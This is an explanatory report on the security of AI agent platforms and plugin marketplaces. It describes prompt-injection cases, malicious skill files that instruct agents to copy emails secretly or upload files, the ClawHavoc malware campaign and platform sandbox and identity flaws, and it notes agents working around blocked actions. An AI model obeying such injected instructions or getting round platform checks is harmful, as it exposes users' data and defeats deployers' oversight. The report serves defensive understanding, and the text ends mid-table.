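# Security maturity of AI agent platforms and their plugin marketplaces, and how deployers manage immature tools

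## What are agent platforms and plugins, and what does security maturity mean?

An AI agent platform is software that connects a large language model to tools, files and accounts and runs it in a loop until a task is done. Software developers use platforms such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw is an open-source platform that people can message through chat services such as Discord. All three accept plugins, which are add-ons, often written by strangers, that teach the agent a procedure or connect it to another service. People find plugins in marketplaces, which are catalogues that anyone can run, from the platform's maker to a lone enthusiast.

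These catalogues grew quickly. Anthropic introduced skills, a kind of plugin made largely of written instructions, in Claude Code in October 2025. Three months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the two largest community catalogues, neither of which vetted its listings.

### One task, from request to result

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The platform combines its standing instructions, the developer's notes on the project, a list of available skills and the request into a long text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model can only produce text, so it replies with a structured request to use a tool, here to run the test suite. The platform checks that request against its permission settings,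 runs the command on the developer's computer, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model.

The model now has the error messages. It issues tool requests to search for the relevant source files, then read them, edit the code, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without another tool request.

The platform carries out every action with the developer's own access, so Claude Code can run any command that the developer could type. Those commands can reach credentials in configuration files, saved logins, and environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. The model can use a credential that isn't in its context. For example, if it directs the platform to upload code, the upload program can read the developer's stored key by itself. Secrets can also enter the context, for instance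 when a command prints its own settings. Claude Code saves every message and tool result in a plain-text file, so a copy of the secret then stays on disk.

Outside text reaches the agent through tool results. A web page, an error message from someone else's library or a comment on a bug report enters the same context as the developer's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read and the agent follows them. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

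*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a customer support agent that reads a ticket from an attacker posing as a customer. The ticket asks the agent to gather logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address, supposedly to help with debugging. The agent may treat this as part of its job, in which case the attacker can steal the data just by filling in a support form. The theft requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who only wants records deleted doesn't need the agent to be able to send data out.

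### What each kind of plugin can do

A skill is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md and, often, some scripts. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the platform puts only the name and description of each skill into the context at the start. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the whole SKILL.md file and may then read other files mentioned there. It can also run a bundled script without reading it, which saves space in the context but means that code may run that neither the user nor the model has read.

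The skill's access depends on where it runs. Pluto Security, a security vendor, says the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but has the user's full local access in Claude Code. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Something outside the program, such as the operating system, enforces the limit, so a hostile program cannot simply ignore it.

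An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. As Errico and colleagues explain, the protocol has two standard arrangements. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and communicates over the web. It receives what the agent sends and may act through an account that the user has connected. A local server is started by the platform on the user's own computer, where it can normally access the same files as the user. Liu and colleagues describe MCP code as running on separately administered servers, which fits only the remote arrangement. Both kinds return text to the model, so even a remote server with no access to the computer can deliver a prompt injection.

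A hook is an action, usually a command, that the platform triggers automatically at a set moment, such as before each tool use or at the end of a session, without involving the model. Anthropic warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file that the user can. Some hooks come in a code repository's settings. In an ordinary session, Claude Code does not run these hooks until the user confirms in a dialog that the folder is trustworthy. In scripted sessions, it shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so a stranger's hooks can run in a folder that no one has approved.

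Bundles package several of these parts, and one installation can switch them all on. A plugin has the user's permissions, or as Anthropic puts it, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." According to Kapner (2026) in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, those permissions cover the terminal, local files and environment variables. Claude Code can list the parts before installation, but for a plugin from a custom marketplace it may show only a notice that the components will be "discovered at installation".

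Platforms differ in how much of a bundle they will run. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, OpenClaw loads plugins written for it inside its own process, but records the contents of compatible bundles without importing their runtime code. OpenAI's Codex keeps the user's existing approval settings after an installation and allows hooks only in plugins that the user installs by hand in the desktop app. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of the code editor Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format that lets one bundle work on several platforms but leaves these differences in place. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Agent Plugins 1.0* that the standard does not require a sandbox, so a bundle gets whatever permissions each platform gives it. The same compromised bundle could therefore do much more damage on one machine than on another.

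### Why a text file can be dangerous

A skill with no scripts still works like a program, because the agent reads its sentences and carries them out with its tools. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to collect a configuration file and send it somewhere, and the model complies, the effect is the same as if a script had done it. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss the instruction because it is written in ordinary language.

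Models often comply with malicious skill files. Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 adversarial skill files in August 2026. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code. These rates cover two platforms and don't measure how often users encounter such files.

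Browser extensions and npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install shared code, had similar security problems as they grew. Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of browser extensions secretly sending out user data, and they argue that extension marketplaces in general grow faster than their security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likens skill registries to early package managers because anyone can submit code, nobody signs it, and nobody tracks where it came from.

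Liu and colleagues see two differences from the older ecosystems, one of which is access. A browser extension works within the browser's permission system, whereas a plugin can often do everything the user can, so its author has no defences to break through after installation. The contrast with npm is weaker, because code from an npm package also runs with the rights of whoever runs it. An agent can still widen that access, because a user may have connected email, chat and company databases to a single program.

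The other difference, which also distinguishes agent plugins from npm packages, is that ordinary language can carry the attack. A reviewer can, at least in principle, work out what a package will do by reading its source code. Errico and colleagues point out that an agent's sequence of actions depends on what it reads while running, so nobody can determine it in advance by inspecting the files.

### Who controls what

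Four parties share control over an agent. The maintainer develops the platform, sets its defaults and fixes its flaws. A publisher writes a plugin and decides what goes into the next version. The marketplace operator chooses what to list and what to take down. The deployer, who may be one person or a company's IT department, picks the platform and plugins, connects the accounts and sets the permissions. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, maintains Claude Code and operates its official marketplace.

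Deployers can easily overestimate how much a marketplace operator has checked. When Errico and colleagues examined the official MCP registry in 2025, publishers only had to prove that they owned a code repository or a web domain to get a listing, and their code was not reviewed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warned that the company did not control what plugins contained and could not verify that they worked as intended. Anthropic also says it automatically validates every version of the plugins in its directory. A publisher may be hostile from the start, as in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace.

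Automatic updates can also shift control from the deployer to the publisher after installation. In Claude Code, Anthropic turns them on by default for its main official marketplace and off for third-party ones. They can bring a publisher's new version to the deployer's machine without the deployer approving it, but turning them off leaves the deployer with the version they looked at, including any flaws the publisher has since fixed.

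The maintainer also decides where the platform's trust boundaries lie, which are the points where a system must check one party's data or requests before acting on them. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one boundary around each gateway, the central process that connects chats, agents and tools. Inside that boundary, everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of other users' sessions. This suits a small team whose members trust each other. But a company that put two rival clients on one gateway would expose each to the other even if the software had no bugs, so OpenClaw's maintainers tell deployers to run separate gateways in such cases.

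### Security maturity

Security maturity is how reliably a project prevents, finds, fixes and reports security failures, as shown by evidence. People often judge it by more visible signs, such as download numbers.

A plugin's popularity is a poor guide to its security. The connector mcp-remote, downloaded more than 437,000 times, had a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the user's machine (Errico and colleagues). *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 skills from ClawHub with its own tool, and over 90% of the most popular ones failed. The tool is strict and rejects a skill if any initial check returns a "block" verdict, so the failure rate doesn't show that nine in ten popular skills are harmful. But it gives no support to the idea that heavily downloaded skills are safe.

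A short list of known bugs is also weak evidence. These lists consist of advisories, published notices that describe a vulnerability and usually name the version that fixes it. Many advisories have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue; the flaw in mcp-remote is CVE-2025-6514. Many also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow. The score does not estimate how likely an attack is.

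A project that nobody examines will have no advisories, and a long list can reflect careless code or many people looking for flaws. The number of advisories also depends on what the maintainer agrees to call a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, login check or sandbox. They also don't count the default setting that lets an agent run commands on the host computer without asking. Both positions follow from their trust model, but they leave real risks out of the total.

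The same trust model can turn a behaviour into a serious flaw. In one advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026), an agent could change gateway settings that a list of forbidden changes had failed to cover. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, but the maintainers still rated the flaw as high severity because they do not trust the model to act for the owner. They replaced the list with a short list of permitted changes.

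Good behaviour by the model is the hardest of these signs to set aside, because a model that ignores more injected instructions will cause fewer incidents. But Anthropic says of its own protections that no system is completely immune to attack, and a hook or a local MCP server can run hostile code without the model agreeing to it. Errico and colleagues point out that even without an attacker, an agent trying to be helpful may reveal a secret while debugging or find another way to do something the platform has just blocked. OpenClaw's maintainers advise deployers to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate the model.

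## How do plugins cause harm, and how many are malicious?

Plugins cause harm in four main ways. A publisher may write one to attack whoever installs it. An honest publisher may leave a flaw that an attacker can use. A plugin that was safe when the deployer installed it may become harmful in a later version. Two plugins that are each safe alone may give an attacker a way in when the same agent uses both.

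Most research is about plugins written to attack their users. The best-documented case is ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread password-stealing software through ClawHub in early 2026.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub had few barriers against hostile publishers. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the first discoveries came between January 27 and February 1, when researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub.

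Koi Security's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) gives the fullest account. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with his own OpenClaw agent's help, and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills (11.9%). Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign because their tactics were nearly identical.

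The attackers used skills to persuade people to install a second program. Someone who wanted to summarise YouTube videos, for example, would find a skill with a plausible name and professional documentation. A "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first. On Windows, the user had to download an archive that the attackers had locked with a password to stop antivirus software from scanning its contents. The instructions supplied the password. On a Mac, the instructions led to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The attackers had encoded the command to hide what it did, and it displayed a harmless-looking web address as it ran. The command fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script then fetched the final program, removed the label that makes macOS check downloaded files, and started the program.

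The Windows program could record keystrokes. The Mac program, Atomic Stealer, copies saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. Its makers rent it to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Accounts differ on who ran the command. Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks* describes the agent showing the user a fake error message and a command that will supposedly fix it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions that told the agent to run the command itself. The difference matters for defence because a sandbox around the agent could contain a command that the agent runs, but not one that the user copies into an ordinary terminal.

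The attackers disguised their plugins as tools that would appeal to people with something to steal. Koi Security counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 software updaters. Another 29 plugins had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

A small number of accounts published most of the malicious skills. Bitdefender identified 14 such accounts, one of which published 354 packages. Another uploaded a new skill every few minutes, presumably with a script. An account created in 2016 had published both clean and malicious skills, which suggests that someone had hijacked it. A publisher's account age and good track record are therefore weak evidence that a plugin is safe.

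The figure of 335 depends on which skills one counts as part of the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi puts a skill called bybit-agent in a separate group of three, while Bitdefender gives it as an example of ClawHavoc. Both groups of skills fetched their Mac malware from the same server.

Some of the skills that Koi did not count as part of the campaign needed no fake prerequisite. Two contained a working search tool for a prediction market, with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. When the user ran a search, the backdoor gave the attacker a live terminal on the user's machine. A supposed weather tool read OpenClaw's settings file, which often holds keys to paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address.

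Koi reported its findings to ClawHub, but the campaign continued. By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and some of the new ones posed as security scanners. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 7.7% because the marketplace grew even faster. ClawHub then introduced automated screening, but on May 17 an account published two skills with the same kind of fake prerequisite, a new server and a different password stealer. Unit 42 reported them, and OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the account. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so Unit 42's work isn't independent confirmation of Koi's.

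### Attacks that work through the agent

ClawHavoc used a skill to trick people in a familiar way, but other malicious skills make more use of the agent. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in their collection from two community catalogues and found two main styles of attack. In 110 of them, the central technique was downloading and running outside code, often while also stealing credentials. Another 16 relied on instructions that overrode the agent's normal behaviour. Only eight combined the two techniques.

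One of the skills that manipulated the agent offered help with email. It contained instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user. Another skill installed hooks that monitored every tool the agent used and sent the results to an outside server. A third was an almost exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. Its publisher had added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. Someone comparing the two versions by eye could easily miss three added lines in a file of nearly 500.

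Most of the harmful content was in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful or dangerous features in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in program files.

A skill can be malicious without containing malware. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes one that charged users each time they ran it and returned only a message that the feature was not ready. ESET, which sells antivirus software, had also seen skills deliver spyware, keyloggers and programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, but it had not yet seen one behave like ransomware.

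### Harm from honest plugins

The code-execution flaw in mcp-remote shows that a plugin can be dangerous without being malicious. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, according to VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*. An attack could begin as soon as the connector reached an untrusted server, even if nobody had tampered with the connector.

Some plugins are vulnerable because of how their publishers designed them. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk examined a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every few hours, the skill had the agent check Moltbook's website for a new version and replace its own instructions with it. They point out that the site's operator could have taken over the agents of 1.5 million users this way, though they don't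 report that it did. An attacker who broke into the website could have done the same.

A plugin can become malicious through an update. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the attacker controlled. According to VentureBeat, this exposed internal memos, invoices and password resets. Reviewing an earlier version would not have revealed the line. ESET warns that a developer could make a skill malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone noticed, which is one reason for deployers to pin the version they approved.

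The clearest example of plugins that are harmful only in combination comes from a test, not an attack on a real user. *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, by Golan Yosef, co-founder of the security company Pynt, describes an agent with one plugin that collected web pages and another that ran commands. The first plugin fetched a malicious page, and the agent's software mistook text on the page for an instruction and passed it to the second plugin. Each plugin did what its publisher intended, so a reviewer who looked at them one at a time could have approved both.

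### How many skills are malicious?

At least seven studies have counted harmful skills, four of them by companies that sell security products. Koi, Snyk and Bitdefender all examined ClawHub in the first days of February 2026. Bitdefender published an early result in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* and a higher one in its later advisory. *ClawdPwned*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, also covers ClawHub.

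The other three studies drew on different catalogues and repositories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched two community catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, for any kind of vulnerability. A month later, the behavioural study by Liu and colleagues, which has the same first author, searched the same catalogues for skills that attacked their users. ESET's threat report for the first half of 2026 has by far the largest sample, drawn from repositories that ESET describes only as popular.

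| Study | Date of data | Marketplace | Skills examined | What it counted | How it confirmed cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Around February 1, 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | Malicious skills | A researcher checked every finding | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi Security, update | February 16, 2026 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | Not stated for the update | 824 (about 7.7%) |
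| Bitdefender | First week of February 2026 | OpenClaw skills | Not stated | Malicious behaviour | Not stated | About 17% |
| Bitdefender, advisory | Early 2026 | ClawHub | Not stated exactly | Malicious skills | Automated scan, with closer study of about 400 | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February 3, 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | Malicious skills | Researchers reviewed some of the flagged skills by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
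| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February 3, 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | Skills with a critical issue | Automated scan | 534 (13.4%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | Skills "likely malicious" | Audit against a standard list of AI security risks | 49 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | December 2025 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 31,132 | Skills with any vulnerability, deliberate or not | Automated scan, tested against skills labelled by hand | 8,126 (26.1%) |
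| Liu and colleagues, behavioural study | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Malicious skills | Scan, then a test run, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| ESET | March to May 2026 | "Popular repositories" | Nearly 900,000 | Skills blocked as malicious | Automated analysis | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

### Why the results differ so much

The two studies by Liu and colleagues used the same catalogues a month apart, yet one result is more than 160 times the other. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of what to count. Catalogue growth may explain a little of it, since the researchers collected nearly five times as many skills from skillsmp.com the second time.

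The 26.1% in the vulnerability study covers skills with code meant to harm users, careless code that an attacker could exploit, or patterns that might become dangerous, such as access to more files than the task needs. A skill could be counted just for failing to specify exact versions of the software it depended on. Only 5.2% of the skills had a feature that the researchers rated as high severity, and even those features suggest malice without proving it, so the 26.1% is not the share of skills that are malicious.

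Scanner errors do little to explain the high figure. When Liu and colleagues tested the vulnerability study's scanner, 86.7% of the skills it flagged had a problem by the study's definition, and it caught 82.5% of the skills that had one. If those rates held across the whole collection, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and about 27% of skills would have a problem.

The behavioural study required much stronger evidence. Its scan flagged 4,287 skills, which the researchers ran in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. They saw suspicious behaviour, such as a fake key leaving the container, in 762 skills. Two researchers then reviewed each of these, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it to be. Most of the 605 they ruled out were legitimate tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's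 defences. A study that relied on pattern matching could have counted many of those as threats.

This strictness makes 0.16% a low estimate. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so it would have missed any attack that waited longer. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the flagged but unconfirmed skills and judged 1.9% to be attacks that the test had missed. Applied to all the unconfirmed skills, that would add about 80 cases and raise the rate to roughly 0.24%. A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If all of those concealed attacks, the rate would be about 4%. The true rate probably lies between these estimates, but the study doesn't show where. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that passed their first scan.

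Differences in checking also explain much of the gap between Koi and Snyk, which examined the same marketplace in the same week and found 341 and 76 malicious skills respectively. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so their 1.9% depends partly on how many skills they managed to read. *ClawdPwned* also arrived at 1.9%, but this looks like a coincidence and shouldn't be taken as confirming either result. Its abstract also reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must have a different denominator.

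Snyk reports that its scanner's critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the researchers had found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the test could hardly reveal kinds of attack that the scanner misses.

Mass copying has an even larger effect on the ClawHub results. Without ClawHavoc, Koi's first audit has six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to what ESET and the behavioural study found elsewhere. The copies were a real danger to anyone browsing ClawHub that week, but the 11.9% rate mostly reflects how fast one group could upload, so it would be a poor forecast for another marketplace or month. The behavioural study has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a single publisher who impersonated 85 brands produced 54.1% of its confirmed cases.

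Other counts of ClawHavoc are harder to reconcile. VPN Central reports that the Chinese security company Antiy had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by February 5, including 677 from one account. The most active account in Bitdefender's count had 354. The companies may have counted on different days, or Antiy may have counted several versions of the same skill.

ESET's low percentage partly reflects the size of its sample. Between March and May, the number of skills it scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, while the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, so the rate fell from about 1% to 0.3%. ESET also classed more than 25,000 skills, or about 2.8%, as suspicious.

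ESET uses "malicious" more broadly than the behavioural study does. It includes skills that automate attacks for security testers, which have legitimate uses. It also includes a video-rating skill that loads the user's key for Google's Gemini service, because ESET was concerned that its authors could later change the instructions to steal the key. A study that required observed theft would not have counted that skill.

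All seven studies are about skills, and there is less evidence on MCP servers. VentureBeat cites Queen's University research on 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model.

### How many people have malicious plugins harmed?

These studies count listings, so a malicious skill that nobody has installed adds as much to the total as one on thousands of computers. None of them measures how often people who install plugins are harmed, which is what matters most to a deployer.

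The share of malicious skills could be very different if weighted by installations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most-used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh, and found no critical issues. Up to 9% had weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as reading text from untrusted websites. If most people install well-known skills from a catalogue like this, their risk may be far below the share of malicious listings. But this is a small sample from one catalogue, and the researchers did not scan its less-used skills for comparison.

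Download counts aren't a reliable way to weight plugins by use, because publishers can inflate them. Snyk's researchers saw numerous malicious skills with significant download counts before ClawHub removed them, but nobody knows how many of those downloads were real. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports a claim by a company called AIR that its test skill had reached 26,000 agents. The figure comes from AIR alone, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace.

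Even a reliable count of installations would not give the number of victims. For a ClawHavoc skill to cause harm, the user or their agent had to follow its fake instructions, and the malware then had to get past any antivirus software. None of the studies measures how often each step succeeded. Bitdefender detected OpenClaw in company networks in hundreds of cases, but that only shows that employees were using it.

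Studies can also miss malicious skills that have been taken offline. Liu and colleagues left 7,353 skills out of their vulnerability study because the code was no longer online, 17.3% of those they had first collected. They note that malicious skills are probably more likely to disappear than legitimate ones. Some users may have installed the malicious skills before they disappeared.

Better data may already exist, since ESET sells software that detects and logs attempts to install harmful skills on its customers' computers. Marketplaces could also count separate accounts instead of raw downloads. Knowing the number of attempts per thousand users would help a deployer judge the risk much more than another estimate of the percentage of listings that are harmful.

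### Do ten plugins carry a 92% risk?

Pynt appears to have directly estimated the danger of using several plugins. Its press release, Pynt (2025), says a single MCP server carries a "9% exploitation risk". Pynt's *State of MCP Security* puts the risk at 36% with two plugins, 52% with three and 92% with ten. VentureBeat reported that ten plugins create a 92% probability of exploitation.

If each plugin carried a separate 9% risk, the chance that at least one of ten would cause a problem would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The 92% figure is higher, so the plugins must make each other more dangerous.

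Pynt checked 281 MCP setups from public documentation and open-source projects for two properties. The first is taking in text that an attacker could control, such as web pages, emails or Slack messages. The second is being able to do something sensitive, such as run code or write files. A system is at risk if it has both properties, whether in one plugin or across two. According to Pynt, 13% of plugins take untrusted input, 72% can perform sensitive actions, and 9% do both.

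Pynt's summary gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces its results. Suppose that 13% of plugins only take untrusted input, 72% only perform sensitive actions, 9% do both and the remaining 6% do neither. A random set of n plugins has no source of untrusted input with probability 0.78ⁿ, and no sensitive action with probability 0.19ⁿ. Sets with neither property appear in both of those terms, so one has to add 0.06ⁿ back. The chance that a set has both properties is then:

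1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

For one, two, three and ten plugins, this gives 9%, 36%, 52% and 92%. These match Pynt's published figures exactly, so this is very likely the calculation behind the claim.

The calculation also probably contains a mistake. Pynt describes 13% as the share of plugins that accept untrusted input and 72% as the share that expose a sensitive capability. Both shares would normally include plugins that do both, but the formula works only if those plugins are excluded. Including them lowers every figure after the first.

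| Number of plugins | Separate 9% risks | Pynt's figures | Pynt's method, with the 9% counted inside the 13% and 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 61% | 92% | 75% |

Whichever version is right, the result is the chance that a few randomly chosen plugins include both an entry point for an attacker and something worth controlling, not the chance of being exploited. The calculation leaves out whether anyone attacks, whether the model follows the injected text, and whether the user must approve the final action. It also has no time period, and a 92% chance of being exploited would mean little without one. Yosef uses the more careful term "high-risk" for the same numbers.

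The calculation also assumes that people pick plugins at random, and it ignores the platform's built-in abilities. Claude Code can already run commands, so adding one plugin that reads untrusted text is enough to meet Pynt's definition of high risk. On a platform without that ability, someone could install ten plugins that never read untrusted text and still not meet the definition. Deployers don't need to estimate the odds, because they know which plugins are installed. They can list which ones read untrusted text and which can take sensitive actions, then avoid giving any agent plugins from both groups.

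## Where do the platforms themselves fail?

A deployer who installs no plugins still relies on the platform's own code to control who can give the agent orders, which commands it can run and which files it can reach. The same kinds of mistakes keep appearing in that code. The *OpenClaw Security Report*, by the security company CertiK, covers most of them in its review of OpenClaw up to March 18, 2026. CertiK traces many to an early assumption that OpenClaw would run in a trusted local setting, but by the time of the review it worked with more than 20 messaging services.

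### Checking one thing and running another

Platforms often check a command before running it, but the check only helps if it covers exactly what will run. OpenClaw checked commands for exact matches with lists of forbidden options. Many programs accept shortened option names, so a shortened forbidden option could pass the check and still take effect. CertiK also found that OpenClaw did not tie its approval of a command to a file path, so a different file could run under the same approval.

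*Claw Chain* (2026), from the data-security software vendor Cyera, describes a similar gap. OpenClaw checked the text of a command before passing it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In some blocks of text, the shell replaces the name of an environment variable with its value. The check covered only the harmless-looking name, so a command that passed could output an API key.

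File paths have the same problem, which can defeat a sandbox. Suppose an agent is allowed to write only inside one project folder, and it asks to write to a file there. The platform looks up the path, confirms that it lies inside the folder and approves the request. It then looks up the path again to write the file. Between the two lookups, a hostile program in the sandbox replaces the file with a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, in this case one outside the folder. The platform follows the link and writes there.

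Cyera found a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in both file reading and file writing in OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use. In this kind of flaw, a program checks a file and then looks it up again by name to use it, so an attacker can swap in a different file between the two steps. The interval is very short, but the attacker can often keep trying until the swap works. The swap is useful when a component with wider access reads and writes files on the agent's behalf, because that component can reach places the agent can't. A common repair is to open the file once, check the opened file, and keep using it instead of looking up its name again.

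CertiK found path-check errors in several OpenClaw modules. Each module had its own checking code, so fixing one did not fix the others. Until the maintainers move all the modules to shared code, an advisory about one path check is a reason to expect more such errors.

### Letting the sender decide who they are

OpenClaw deployers can use an allowlist to limit who can message an agent. CertiK's cumulative count is more than 60 past issues that let people who weren't on the list get past it. One cause was that OpenClaw identified people by details they could change. For example, if a list uses display names and the chat service lets users pick any name, a stranger can adopt the owner's. A permanent account number assigned by the service is much harder to fake.

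OpenClaw also failed in some cases to verify webhooks, the automatic messages one online service sends another when something happens. Without verification, an attacker who finds the receiving address can forge a message that appears to come from the chat service.

Cyera found that part of OpenClaw decided whether a request came from the owner by reading a field called senderIsOwner, which the sender could set. A program on the same machine with a valid access token could therefore claim to be the owner and change the gateway's settings. OpenClaw should have checked its own record of who had logged in.

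OpenClaw's gateway also treated access from the local network as proof of identity, according to CertiK. But an attacker can send requests from the owner's computer too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a web page in the user's browser can reach a poorly protected program on the same machine. An attacker who got past OpenClaw's gateway gained control of its commands, files and browser.

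### Restrictions that child sessions lose

An agent can hand part of a task to a child session, which the platform starts for it. The child session must be at least as restricted as its parent. Otherwise, an attacker who has manipulated a sandboxed agent can have it start a less restricted child session to do what the sandbox forbids.

CertiK found that OpenClaw's sandbox restrictions did not always reach child sessions or secondary endpoints, which are additional addresses programs can use to call the platform. It recommends that every child process inherit its parent's limits and be unable to loosen them. Deployers can test whether the restrictions reach child sessions by placing a dummy file outside the sandbox and asking a restricted agent to have a child session read it.

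### Trusting files in the project folder

Many developer tools read settings from the project folder, and some of those settings contain commands. This helps a team share its setup, but it is dangerous when the folder comes from a stranger. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) reports that North Korean attackers have used the code editor VS Code this way during fake job interviews. A task in a project's settings can run as soon as someone opens the folder and agrees to trust it. After that, malicious changes to the same project can run without VS Code asking again.

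Agents increase the danger because they can write these files as well as read them. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes an attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor. Hostile text from a website led the agent to add an entry to the file that lists its MCP servers. Windsurf didn't show the user what would change, and it ran the command in the new entry without further action by the user.

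A related flaw affected six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz used a malicious repository to make agents act outside their workspaces. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. There was no evidence that criminals had used it.

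### Services open to the internet

Some deployers put a platform on the public internet, where anyone can try to connect to it. CertiK reports more than 135,000 exposed OpenClaw instances in 82 countries. In May 2026, Cyera reported about 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines. These counts are rough at best, since Cyera's two figures differ almost threefold, and they don't separate instances that require a password from those that don't.

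LangFlow, an open-source AI tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to any visitor without requiring a password. The visitor could then add an MCP server and choose the command to start it, which was enough to take over the machine. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, but OX Security found 915 instances on the public internet. OX Security reported the problem on January 11, 2026, and the maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until March 18.

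CertiK considers careless deployment, such as turning off the sandbox or giving the agent more tools than it needs, at least as dangerous as flaws in the code.

### Cyera's four-part chain

Cyera combined four flaws into an attack that starts with hostile code inside OpenClaw's sandbox. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection could put the code there. The attacker then steals files and keys, gains the owner's privileges and sets up lasting access.

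| Flaw | CVSS score | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
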